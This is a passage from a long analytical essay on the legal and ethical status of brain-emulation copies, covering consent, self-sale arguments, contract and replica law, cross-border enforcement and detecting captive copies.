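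Suppose that a company pays the engineer's children $2 million. In return, it may make unlimited copies of her for any purpose, no copy may stop working, the company keeps all the income, and the terms last for ever. If the company runs a million copies for 40 years at five times human speed, they will live through

1,000,000 × 40 × 5 = 200 million years.

Apart from the hardware, each year of a copy's life will have cost the company one cent.

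### Whether the copy made the promise

On one reading, each copy is a continuation of the engineer. It remembers reading the contract and wanting the money for children it still thinks of as its own. If it asks to stop, the company can answer that the copy agreed to the terms and got what it wanted.

Even on this reading, the promise is strange because it commits a million futures instead of one, each for a full lifetime. Hanson raised a similar puzzle in 1994 when he asked which copies should be punished for a crime that one of them commits. If the engineer had promised only "a lifetime of service", a court could not easily tell whether the first copy's work fulfilled the promise or whether every copy owed the same again. The company's contract removes the doubt by requiring a lifetime of service from every copy, but she probably could not picture what that meant.

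On the other reading, each copy is a new person who has inherited someone else's memory of signing. Chomanski observes that an airline passenger chooses to depend on the pilot, whereas an emulation can't choose whether to be created. Signing the contract is then like selling one's child's labour for life.

Under contract law, two people can agree to give a third person a benefit, but they generally cannot impose a duty on someone who is not a party. If the copies are new people, the clauses that take their income and forbid them to stop would fail. A clause hiring a protection agency for them would survive because it benefits them. The clause allowing unlimited copies might survive too, since it gives the company permission but imposes no duty on the copies. So even the reading most favorable to the copies could let one buyer create a million of them and keep as many as chose to stay.

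The company could reply that it would not have made the copies on other terms, so the copies have no complaint as long as their lives are worth living. The philosopher Gregory Kavka tested this kind of reply in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982). He imagined a couple who do not plan to have a child until a rich man offers them $50,000 for one he can keep as a slave. They accept and buy a yacht. The child's life is worth living, and the child would not have existed without the sale. Kavka thought the couple still did wrong, because they created a person merely as a means to something else. Most people would probably agree, and the engineer's contract is hard to distinguish from the couple's.

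The two readings may each be right at different times. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit suggested that a commitment can weaken as the person who made it changes. A copy made five minutes ago to finish a report, having agreed before the split to end that evening, is still strongly connected to that promise. A copy that has lived separately for twenty years may have only a slight connection to what it agreed to before the scan. Limiting how long any waiver lasts would roughly put this idea into law without affecting short, routine agreements.

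A legislature could avoid the question of identity by making every waiver provisional until the copy has woken up and accepted it. The copy would need somewhere to go if it refused, or it would be choosing between work and deletion. Thirty days of independent running time at $40 an hour would cost

30 × 24 × $40 = $28,800 per copy,

which a serious employer could afford. The rule would also have to stop the company from restarting a copy until it gave the right answer.

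### Selling oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves, but he made an exception for someone who sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and this choice gives up all his later ones. Mill concluded that nobody has a right to be "free not to be free".

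Mill made a second argument in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that fits the words "for ever" even better. He trusted people to judge their own interests because they learn from experience. That reason doesn't apply when someone makes an irrevocable decision before having any experience of the arrangement. The engineer has never been an emulation, and her contract makes the decision final before any copy can learn what being one is like.

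Robert Nozick took the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery and answered, "I believe that it would." In his view, people own themselves and may give up what they own. A state that forbids the sale treats an adult as incompetent to run his own life. Mill's argument has a gap that helps Nozick, because people may do other things that end their freedom, including agreeing to a scan that destroys the brain. A defender of Mill could answer that slavery is worse than merely ending one's freedom, because it leaves a living person in someone else's power.

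Nozick's defence covers the engineer's contract only if her copies are her. He thought people may do what they like to themselves unless they owe somebody else a duty not to. If the copies are new people, she has sold a million others, and Nozick would have to accept that each of them owns themselves, because his theory starts from self-ownership. Mill's objection applies either way, since the waiver destroys the engineer's own liberty if the copies are her and harms other people if they are not.

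The disagreement is also narrower when the concern is concentrated control, because Nozick objects to protecting adults from themselves. He gives no reason why other people should have to accept a person's sale of her scan when a million obedient copies of her might police them.

### What courts refuse to enforce

Courts in England and the United States generally will not order anyone to perform personal services. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the soprano Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing only at Benjamin Lumley's London theatre, then accepted a better offer from a rival. The judge barred her from singing for the rival but said he could not make her sing for Lumley. A singer under such an order can live on savings or do other work. A copy that could not work for anyone else, and had to pay for its hardware every hour, would be much closer to being forced to work.

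The usual remedy for a broken promise to work is money. The copies could not pay damages because they have no income under the engineer's contract. An American debtor can also ask a bankruptcy court to cancel most debts, and courts do not enforce loan terms that waive this right.

California also limits the length of personal service contracts. The best-known case on this limit was brought by the actress Olivia de Havilland against Warner Bros., which had suspended her for refusing roles and added the lost time to her contract. In 1944 a state appeals court held that the studio could enforce the contract for no more than seven calendar years, and that she could not waive this protection in advance. The same rule would release the engineer's copies after seven years, although a copy running at five times human speed would have done 35 years' work by then.

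These rules restrain courts more than hosts. A company that controls the hardware doesn't need a judge's permission to punish a copy that stops working. The law against peonage, or forced labour to pay off a debt, goes further because it makes the employer a criminal. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. An 1867 federal statute voids arrangements that force people to work off a debt, even if they began the work voluntarily.

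Alonzo Bailey, a farm worker, took a $15 advance on a year's work and left after about a month. Alabama law treated leaving without repaying as evidence of fraud, which was a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court struck the law down because the state was in effect using prison to make people work off debts. Bailey still owed the money but could not be made to stay. Applied to copies, the ruling would allow Hanson's loans for hardware while leaving each copy free to change jobs.

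The Thirteenth Amendment's protection has two serious gaps. The first is military service. The Supreme Court rejected a Thirteenth Amendment challenge to the draft in 1918, and volunteers can't simply resign from the army. A ministry that enlisted copies as soldiers could argue that the usual freedom to quit did not apply to them, and soldiers are the workers whose obedience matters most to a would-be ruler. The second gap is that the amendment may not cover emulations at all. In 2012 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit on behalf of five captive orcas, holding that the amendment protects only persons. If judges decided that emulations, like orcas, are not persons, the strongest legal barrier to the engineer's contract would disappear.

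### Take-it-or-leave-it contracts for uploads

Most people would never negotiate a contract like the engineer's. They would get a standard form, which lawyers call a contract of adhesion if the customer can only accept it or walk away. Marinotti and Lubin's JURIST commentary on *Upload* examines such a form. While dying on a hospital trolley, the hero, Nathan, agrees to Horizen's terms of service, which include giving up his legal personhood.

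Marinotti and Lubin argue that current California law would uphold these terms. A court there will not reject a standard form merely because the company surprised the customer or had all the bargaining power. The terms must also be substantively unconscionable, meaning overly harsh or one-sided. They think judges would not find the terms harsh, because the law does not count uploads as people who can be mistreated. The waiver would then leave an upload without standing to challenge it.

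This is a convincing account of how a company could trap its customers, but the contract is probably easier to attack than they suggest. California's statute directs judges to consider whether a term was unconscionable when the parties made the contract. Nathan was then alive and undoubtedly a person, and a term that strips a dying man of every future legal remedy looks harsh. Private parties also can't normally decide who counts as a person in law. Horizen's clause should therefore have no effect if the state recognises uploads as persons, and Horizen hardly needs the clause if the state does not.

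Finding someone to bring the case is harder. Nathan can't sue, and his girlfriend, who pays for the account, may like things as they are. One option is to let civil society groups sue on behalf of uploads they have never met, much as the Kenyan ruling let such groups challenge Worldcoin. Lawmakers could also refuse to recognise any scan contract signed in a medical emergency. Some dying people would then lose their only chance of being uploaded, unless the law let a company preserve the brain at once and settle the other terms later with the first copy or an independent representative.

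### Laws on digital replica contracts

Performers have already signed waivers that remain in force after the job ends. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts against public policy* (2024) quotes a legislator's warning that some entertainment contracts granted full and permanent use of a performer's voice and likeness. SAG-AFTRA sponsored the resulting bill, and the committee received no opposition to it.

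Under California law, as given in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, a replica clause is unenforceable only if it meets all three of these conditions. The clause must allow a replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person. It must lack a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. And the person must not have been represented by either a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms stated clearly in a signed document, or a union whose agreement covers replicas. The rule applies to new performances recorded from the start of 2025.

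New York's version took effect in January 2025 (Right of Publicity Roadmap, *New York*) and has nearly the same test (New York State Senate, *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas*, 2025). Under both laws, even a vague clause can be valid if the replica's use fits the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.

Because all three conditions must hold, a buyer needs to avoid only one. If the engineer's company listed "engineering, clerical, police and military work, in any number of copies, without limit of time", it could argue that the description was specific, even though it covers almost everything. Bloomberg Government's *Digital Replica Legislation Demands Precise Contract Language* (2025) found no court decisions interpreting the phrase as of March 2025. The company could also arrange for her to have a lawyer. If legal advice cost $500 a person,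 a ministry seeking 10,000 waivers would pay

10,000 × $500 = $5 million,

a small addition to the $800 million it would spend on police training.

These statutes protect people from signing something they have not understood, but they do not limit how many replicas a buyer makes or how long it uses them. An engineer with good legal advice could still sign away everything. California's law also leaves exclusivity promises in place, so a performer might escape the replica clause and still be unable to license a replica to anyone else.

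A pending federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would limit waivers covering digital replicas of a person's voice and appearance. Under the U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), each person would own a right over such replicas and could not transfer it during their lifetime. They could license it for at most ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the uses. A licence covering a child would need a court's approval, last no more than five years and end when the child turned 18.

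A child's licence ends at 18 because someone else signed it, and the new adult should be able to decide for themselves. Under a similar rule, a copy's licence could end when the copy wakes, so that the copy can make its own decision.

The other provisions would work badly for scans. The ten-year limit applies while the person is living, and after death the heirs may license or sell the right without it. Since scanning kills the person, the protection would end just as the scan became usable. A union agreement that covers replicas also replaces the bill's limits, which suits a strong union better than a weak one. And a replica made under a licence may stay in use, on the licence's terms, after the licence ends. This is sensible for a film, which the studio should not have to withdraw from cinemas, but with an emulated workforce the ministry would only have to stop making new copies after ten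 years and could keep the million it already had.

The bill concerns voices and images that reach the public, so a company could run copies privately without breaking it. It defines an individual as a human being, living or dead, which would leave an emulation's own rights in doubt.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although senators from both parties worried about free speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Cruz objected, asking whether the bill might cover satire and AI-generated political images. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends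 in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cruz's objection would have little force against limits on scan licences, since a ministry that staffs an office with copies is not producing satire or political commentary.

If the bill passes, it may also prevent states from trying stricter rules. A summary in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, lists preemption of future state laws on digital replicas among the bill's effects.

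### Taking rights back after 35 years

American copyright law has long experience with a right that people cannot waive in advance, though authors could sign away an earlier version of it. Under an older statute, copyright lasted 28 years and the author could then renew it for another 28, which gave authors a second chance to bargain once they knew what a work was worth. Publishers responded by asking authors to sign over the renewal along with the original rights. George Graff, who co-wrote the words of "When Irish Eyes Are Smiling", sold his interest in that song and others, including the renewal, for $1,600 in 1917. In *Fred Fisher Music Co. v. M. Witmark & Sons* (1943), the Supreme Court held him to the sale.

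Under section 203 of the Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1976, an author who transferred rights in 1978 or later can generally end the transfer during a five-year period that begins 35 years after signing. The author must give between two and ten years' notice. The right survives "any agreement to the contrary", so a publisher cannot get the author to waive it in the first contract. If the author has died, the family can use the right.

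Authors have used the termination right less than its supporters hoped. Joshua Yuvaraj, Rebecca Giblin and colleagues (2022) collected the termination notices that the Copyright Office had recorded up to 2020, and these covered only a small fraction of the works old enough to qualify. Many works are worth too little after 35 years to justify hiring a lawyer. Some authors miss the deadlines or have never heard of the right.

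Others have to fight over whether the right applies at all, because section 203 excludes works made for hire, which belong to the employer from the start. A group of musicians led by John Waite sued Universal Music over this in 2019. In 2023 a judge refused to let them proceed as a class, partly because the court would have to examine each artist's circumstances separately. A scanning company would probably claim the same exclusion by describing the scan as its technicians' work.

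The number of notices may understate the effect. Paul Heald (2018) found that books old enough for authors to reclaim were more likely to be in print than comparable books that authors could not reclaim. A publisher who knows that an author can leave has a reason to reprint the book or offer better terms. An employer of copies might behave better for the same reason, if the copies could leave.

Thirty-five years is too long for a check on power. A copy running at five times human speed would live through 175 years before a notice could take effect, and a ruler could take over a country in the meantime. Section 203 also has the same exception as the NO FAKES Act, so a film based on a novel can stay in circulation after the novelist takes back the rights.

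The best feature of section 203 to borrow is its ban on waiving the right in advance. Its main weakness is that someone has to send notice to use the right, and a captive copy can't do that. A licence that expires unless both sides renew it would protect people who don't know their rights, so the ten-year limit in the NO FAKES Act is a better model than section 203. Contented copies and honest employers would have less certainty, however, because each would have to plan for the other's refusal to renew.

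### When the company holding the scan fails

The engineer might trust the company that signs her contract, but a permanent contract will probably outlast the company. The genetic testing firm 23andMe held data on about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It had disclosed in its privacy policy that it might sell or transfer their information in a bankruptcy. Many customers had paid for an ancestry report and had probably not thought about who might later own their DNA data.

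The drug company Regeneron first agreed to buy 23andMe's business for $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then won a final round of bidding with $305 million. More than two dozen states sued to stop any sale of the data without each customer's express consent. The bankruptcy judge approved TTAM's purchase in June, and it closed in July. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

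Part of the legal argument concerned the structure of the deal. 23andMe moved the business into a new subsidiary and sold the subsidiary to TTAM, so that the company holding the data would change owners without handing the data to anyone else. A scan licence that only forbids transfer could be evaded the same way. A ministry could buy the licensee and get its copies without asking any source person. The licence would therefore need to end, or require fresh consent, whenever control of the licensee changed.

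American bankruptcy law already has something similar for personal services. If a singer has agreed to perform for one promoter, a bankruptcy court generally cannot assign her contract to another without her consent. The engineer's copies would be much safer if judges applied that rule to them instead of treating them as a database.

Customers could ask 23andMe to delete their data, and the company's interim chief executive told Congress that about 1.9 million had done so since the filing. That is roughly one customer in eight, after heavy news coverage and warnings from state attorneys general. If the heirs of 10,000 source people responded at the same rate, a buyer would keep about 8,700 of the licences. Heirs might act more often when the file is a relative's whole mind, but those who receive royalties would have a reason not to.

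A failing company would also have to keep its copies running. At $40 an hour, a million copies working round the clock would cost

1,000,000 × 24 × $40 = $960 million a day.

No bankrupt firm could pay to keep its copies running during a sale lasting nearly four months, as 23andMe's did. It would pause them, and they would wake up working for whoever had won the auction. A law could require licensees to deposit enough money with an independent trustee for each copy to run for a few weeks and look for a new employer. This would make copying more expensive and favour large companies, which is a drawback for anyone worried about concentrated control.

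### What revocation could still reach

Suppose the law voids the engineer's waiver and lets her representative revoke the licence after five years. By then the company is running a million copies and has sent backups to contractors in several cities.

Revocation is easiest to apply to the stored files. Under European data protection law, an organisation that must erase someone's data must also tell the others it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A similar rule for scans would require the company to pass the revocation to its contractors, who would pass it to theirs. This would work to the extent that the records were complete and everyone complied.

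After a revocation, the company might also have to delete some of what it had made from the scan. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models developed with its users' photos, as well as photos it had kept after people closed their accounts. A regulator could order the company to delete an AI system trained to imitate the engineer's copies. If the company had instead sold that system to thousands of customers, the order would come too late to remove it from most of them. Deletion also wouldn't affect bridges already built to the copies' designs or secrets the copies had already revealed.

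For the running copies, revocation should probably cancel the waiver without shutting them down. Each copy would be free to stop, keep its wages and move to another host, and enforcing the engineer's rights wouldn't require killing a million people. The company could no longer compel the copies, even if some chose to stay. Because the host controls their messages, the law would need to give an outsider the right to speak to each copy privately and tell it about the revocation, much as the independent assessor interviews a kidney donor alone.

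None of this reaches a file that someone has secretly kept, and the share of files destroyed is a poor measure of the danger that remains. A carmaker that repairs 99.9% of the cars in a recall removes nearly all of the danger. But if the company and its contractors erase 99.9% of a million files, 1,000 complete scans of the engineer remain, and a holder with enough hardware could make a million copies from any one of them.

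## Moving scans and copies to lenient jurisdictions

A contractor with one of those 1,000 files would not need to hide it if another country allowed anyone to run it. A three-petabyte scan takes 67 hours to transfer, so a company could move the file abroad within three days of hearing about a new law, then rent hardware there.

Copies could travel over the same networks if their hosts let them. A copy that has no right to resign in its home country could move to a country that grants that right. Competition between countries could therefore weaken or strengthen scan rights, depending on who chooses the destination.

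### Who chooses the country

Chomanski hopes that emulations will choose whichever citizenship they like. In his sketch, countries would compete to offer them good conditions in return for tax revenue, a bargain he sums up as "no protection without taxation".

This works only if the copy decides where it runs. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a copy earns $85,000 a year and its hardware costs $80,000. A million free copies would have $5 billion a year left over, and a country could attract them with good laws and tax part of that. But if a holder controls the copies and keeps their wages, the holder has the $5 billion and can offer a country the same tax in return for a law that stops copies from leaving. The country would collect the same revenue either way, and the holder can bring all million copies in a single agreement.

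To give the copy the choice, a law would have to require the host to send the copy's current file to the new country and delete the original. The new country would also have to admit the copy before it arrived, since the copy could not apply for asylum until somebody ran it. Hanson warned in 1994 that without strong encryption, emulations might be wary of travelling as data, because a thief who recorded the transmission would have a duplicate. A holder moving a scan faces a similar risk of theft but would lose only money, while a copy that moved might be run by the thief.

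The governments with the most to lose from departures would try hardest to prevent them. East Germany closed the border in Berlin in 1961, after roughly three million people had left the country. A ministry could stop its copies from leaving much more easily, by cutting their outside network connection.

Even if copies could move freely, a ruler's workforce might not shrink. A ruler who still has the scan can replace each copy that leaves, and the copies that stay will tend to be the obedient ones. Being able to leave would therefore protect copies better than it would limit rulers, unless a copy's departure also ended the ruler's permission to replace it.

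### When one country outgrows the others

Shulman argues that a country could gain overwhelming economic and military power by allowing practices that other countries forbid. He was writing about families of copies whose members accept deletion, but the argument applies to any rule that slows copying. If economies double within weeks, even a short period of faster growth produces an enormous lead. Other countries might then drop their rules to keep up. If they kept their rules, the leading country's influence would spread anyway, perhaps by force, and with a large enough lead that country could disarm the others.

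Suppose that two economies start at the same size, and that one doubles every month while the other doubles every year. After twelve months the ratio between them is

2^12 ÷ 2^1 = 4,096 ÷ 2 = 2,048.

The permissive country need not start out large. If it had 0.1% of the world economy and its output doubled every month while everyone else's doubled every year, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in just under eleven months. Hanson told io9 that if most governments are cautious about the first emulations, he expects the new economy to grow in the few places that welcome it, and those places "would soon dominate the world".

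No economy has ever grown nearly this fast. China's took about seven years to double even in its fastest decades. Monthly doubling would also require a huge amount of hardware. If a country began with a million heavily compressed copies and doubled them every month, it would have about four billion after a year. At 20 chips each, they would need about 82 billion chips, some 800 times the world stock projected for the end of 2027. Countries that make chips, or the machines for making them, could slow a permissive rival by refusing to sell, but only until the rival's emulated engineers learned to build their own factories.

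The ratio of 2,048 also compares unrestricted copying with something close to a ban. A milder rule would slow growth much less. If licence fees and inspections made a country's doubling time 5% longer, a permissive rival that started at the same size would be about 1.5 times as large after a year and seven times as large after five. Shulman's argument is therefore strong against prohibition, but countries with modest rules would have some time to negotiate.

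Countries would face less competitive pressure to loosen their rules on brain scans if capable AI arrived before brain emulation. A country could then use AI to grow quickly while keeping those rules strict, and most of the pressure would fall on its AI laws instead.

### Which parts of a scan right would survive

Hanson applies the same reasoning to minimum wages. Suppose that a country sets a minimum of $100,000 a year for a copy when the market wage is $85,000. An employer with a million copies would save

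$15,000 × 1,000,000 = $15 billion a year

by moving them abroad. An employer that stayed could save as much by running hidden copies, which are copies run without permission on hardware the holder conceals. Hanson expects more evasion the further the minimum rises above the market wage, and thinks that preventing it might take draconian enforcement. A compulsory royalty of $5 an hour would create a similar incentive, at $10,000 per copy per year.

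He expects the rules most likely to last to be those that make a country more competitive, such as intellectual property law that encourages innovation. The part of a scan right that bans theft fits that description, because a copy family that has spent $10 million training a tax specialist would prefer to do business where the police pursue pirates. Competition might therefore preserve that ban while weakening the copies' right to resign, the source person's power to revoke and any limit on the number of copies. The weakened protections would be the ones that restrain a ruler, and the surviving ban would protect the ruler's own collection of scans.

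Hanson also argued in 1994 that an outright ban would only delay emulation, because without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop it anyway. He thought the delay would make the transition more sudden, since the supporting technology would be more mature, and that this would increase the risk of war and unrest. His argument assumes that governments would waste the extra years, but they could use them to write laws and agree on treaties.

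Human reproductive cloning is a partial counterexample. Dozens of countries have banned it, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, even though Dolly the sheep was born in 1996. But no country could expect to dominate the world economy by cloning people, so few had much reason to allow it.

Hanson wants politicians to tax emulations and their copies, rather than impose a ban, and to compensate the people who lose out. He concedes that if each copy is counted separately, this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. His reasoning also implies that the tax would drive copies and their employers to countries with lower taxes.

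### Fines that Clearview AI did not pay

The European Union already claims authority over foreign companies that hold data about people in Europe. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers a company with no European office if it monitors the behaviour of people there. The American company Clearview AI has been the hardest test of that claim. It has collected more than 60 billion photos from the internet without asking the people in them, and sells police forces a tool that identifies people from their faces.

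Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, according to PPC Land. France added €5.2 million because the company sent no proof that it had obeyed the first order, as IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* reports. The total is

€20m + €20m + €20m + €30.5m + €5.2m = €95.7 million.

By April 2025, Clearview had not paid any of its European fines and appeared not to have deleted the data, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). The company has no known offices or assets in the EU for a regulator to seize, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect European fines. Greece tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody came to collect the papers. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had never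 expected to be paid and had imposed the maximum fine to shame the company.

Clearview says European law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. If it does have no customers there, regulators have kept its product off the European market, but they have not removed Europeans from its database. A scan right enforced in the same way might keep unlicensed copies of the engineer out of European offices without stopping a million of them from working elsewhere.

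Regulators and campaigners have since tried to pursue people instead of assets. The Dutch authority began investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could face prison if a prosecution succeeded, particularly if they travelled to Europe. This approach might work against the head of a scanning company who visits Europe, but it would be much less likely to work against a government minister who stays in their own country.

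Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its regulator fined Clearview more than £7.5 million. According to noyb, this is the only European fine that Clearview has appealed. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator lacked the power to impose it. A higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026. The news media had reported no judgment by early December.

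Clearview contends that the law does not cover work it does for foreign governments, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). The campaign group Privacy International replied that only governments themselves can claim such immunity. If the judges side with Clearview, a company running the engineer's copies for a foreign ministry could make the same argument, and the right would be weakest against the most dangerous buyers.

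Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business. This suggests that a data company would fear an enforceable deletion order far more than a fine. Clearview's former chief executive had said the company could not single out French residents because a photo does not reveal where a person lives. A scanning company could not make a similar argument, since it would know whose brain it had scanned.

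### Choosing a regulator inside Europe

A company with a European office can influence which regulator supervises it by choosing where to put its European headquarters, because under the GDPR its lead regulator in cross-border cases is the one in the country of its main European establishment. Google, Meta and several other American technology companies chose Ireland. Clearview has no European office and therefore no lead regulator. Heise's *Clearview* explains that each national authority can therefore fine the company, but only on behalf of people in that authority's country.

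Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and companies can spend years on appeals. Unlike Clearview, however, these companies have assets in Europe and will probably have to pay if they lose.

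Delay is the more serious problem. In September 2026 the commission fined Google €403 million over its handling of users' location data. The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) traces the case to complaints dating back to 2018. By November Google was challenging the fine in court, as The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reports. Copies running at five times human speed would have lived through about 40 years between the first complaints and the decision.

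Judging the law by unpaid fines underestimates its effect, because Google had already changed several of its practices by the time of the decision. The Irish commission has also become more productive. It concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, up 43% on the year before, and imposed more than €530 million in fines, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. A regulator that takes years can still change how a permanent business behaves, but it would be of little use against a ministry that needed its copies for only six months.

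### When rules spread abroad

Strict rules sometimes spread to places where no regulator can enforce them. In May 2018, just before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft announced that it would extend the law's main rights, including the rights to see, correct and delete personal data, to its consumer customers worldwide. Users in countries such as Brazil and Kenya gained some of the protection written for Europeans.

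The American law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. In her account, companies adopt a large market's rules everywhere when they can't do without its customers and one worldwide standard is cheaper than several. The customers matter because a company can move its servers out of Europe but can't move the 450 million people who live there.

Facebook reacted to the same law in the opposite way. About 1.5 billion of its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, which would have brought them under the GDPR. In April 2018 the company confirmed that it would move their contracts to its American parent. It kept its European users and followed European rules for them, because it could easily treat the two groups differently.

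Scan holders could often do what Facebook did. A company could serve European clients with licensed copies that are free to resign and everyone else with captive copies, though it would have to keep two sets of servers. Scan rights would spread more readily where one team of copies has to serve every customer, such as the team maintaining a worldwide payment system. Other governments may also copy a law they admire. Ioannis Kouvakas of Privacy International told Solomon that the GDPR had become a model for several data protection laws elsewhere, but added that it "means nothing if it cannot be properly enforced".

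### What each remedy would have to detect

A country with strong scan rights could refuse to import anything made by unlicensed copies. But its inspectors could not tell from a legal memo or bridge design whether a free copy, a captive copy or an AI system had produced it.

Governments could reverse the burden of proof. Since 2022 American law has presumed that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise, so customs officers mainly need to establish where the goods came from. A similar law could presume that remote work from countries without scan rights involves forced labour by copies. This would be easier to enforce than a search for individual copies, but it would also hurt honest firms and free copies in those countries, who might struggle to prove that no forced labour was involved.

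Regulators could also pressure the few companies that connect foreign sellers to local customers. An EU ban on AI apps that generate fake nude images of real people took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta to explain their part in distributing such apps. For emulated labour, the equivalent companies would be cloud providers and payment firms. They can see where money and data go, but usually not whether a copy consented.

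Regulators can hold buyers liable even when the seller is out of reach. Fortune (2024) reports that the Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview and warned companies working with it of "hefty fines". Sweden had already fined its national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the tool. Investigators would need the buyer's invoices and contracts, and a way to trace work through subcontractors.

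The penalty would have to be large enough to make up for the cases they missed. If a buyer saves $15,000 a year on each unlicensed copy and investigators catch one buyer in ten, the fine must exceed

$15,000 ÷ 0.1 = $150,000 per copy per year.

Buyers could reasonably demand a register of licensed copies to check against, so that a firm whose supplier deceived it wouldn't face the same penalty as one that never asked whether its copies were licensed.

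Import rules and buyer liability can do little to stop a ruler who uses copies to police their own population, because that ruler sells nothing abroad and is also the buyer. Only other governments could apply pressure, and a treaty would give them agreed grounds for doing so.

A modest treaty could resemble the 1980 Hague Convention on child abduction, in which more than 100 countries agree to return wrongfully removed children and let the courts of each child's home country decide custody. Countries could agree to free or return a copy taken abroad without permission, erase the stored scan and collect one another's fines. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which Solomon cites, recommended formal agreements with foreign regulators because many countries do not enforce foreign administrative penalties. To enforce the treaty, officials would need to know only where a particular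 copy or file was, but they could never be sure that no backup remained.

A treaty limiting the total number of copies would be far harder to verify, because inspectors would have to find every large collection of suitable hardware and establish what was running on it. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side, with precautions against cheating. The team would run inside open-source software that protected its members from tampering, and each member could alert the outside world independently. Their messages would be public, and short enough to leave little room for hidden codes.

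Every country with enough hardware to run the copies would have to join such a treaty, and inspectors would have to work quickly. If a country started with the permitted number of copies and doubled it every month, inspectors would find twice the limit after one month and 64 times the limit after six. By then the country might be strong enough to ignore them.

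## Enforcement by people who are not emulations

Even an excellent scan right would depend on human police, judges and voters to enforce it, at least at first. They might never learn of a violation, or might act too slowly to help. A copy might have no way to reach a court, and officials might have little reason to help it. These problems need different remedies, since a faster court would not help a copy that nobody knows about.

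### Detection

A relative or employer usually notices when someone is kidnapped, but duplicating a scan leaves the original in place, so nobody goes missing. Bostrom and Shulman point out that unauthorised copying, imprisonment and even murder could all happen invisibly inside one computer. They suggest that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse.

A thief would have plenty of files to choose from. Hanson expects that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. An emulation that did so all year would leave

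12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 saved states,

and a thief could start a working copy from any of them.

A running copy uses electricity, which gives investigators a clue. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a heavily compressed copy on 20 chips would draw 14 kilowatts. A million copies would draw 14 gigawatts, about the output of 14 large nuclear reactors, which no grid operator could overlook. But the operator sees only how much power a data centre uses, not what it runs. An AI company with 100,000 chips could give a tenth of them to 500 captive copies without changing its electricity bill. If capable AI arrives before emulation, many data centres will be large enough to hide copies in this way.

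Investigators who got inside the building might still not recognise a copy. A reader on Overcoming Bias raised Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it behaves in a particular way. Regulators could reduce this obstacle by requiring operators to run only software that inspectors know how to check.

The same reader's more serious point is that the encrypted simulation Sandberg suggested to protect emulations could also hide captive copies from an inspector. If encryption made a copy 1,000 times as expensive to run, the cost would rise from $40 to $40,000 an hour. That is far too much for a firm looking for cheap labour, but a government might pay it to question one prisoner.

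### Speed

Hanson told io9 that a typical emulated office worker might run a thousand times faster than a human. For that worker, a thirty-day inquiry would last

30 × 1,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 82 years.

A one-month delay would last five months for an emulation running at five times human speed, which is a more realistic speed for early emulations. The delay would become more harmful as hardware improved and emulations ran faster.

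A faster mind needs proportionately more hardware, so a captor could use the same machines to run either one copy at a thousand times human speed or a thousand copies at human speed. Both would produce 82 years of work during the inquiry, but the single fast copy would lose a lifetime, while each of the thousand would lose a month.

A judge could order the host to pause the copies as soon as a credible complaint arrived. The copies would experience no delay, and the captor would lose the copies' work. But an honest employer would lose its staff for a month whenever a competitor made a plausible accusation. Courts could require the accuser to post a bond against this harm, as they often do when someone asks for an urgent order. However, a bond would also deter accusers with little money.

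### Standing

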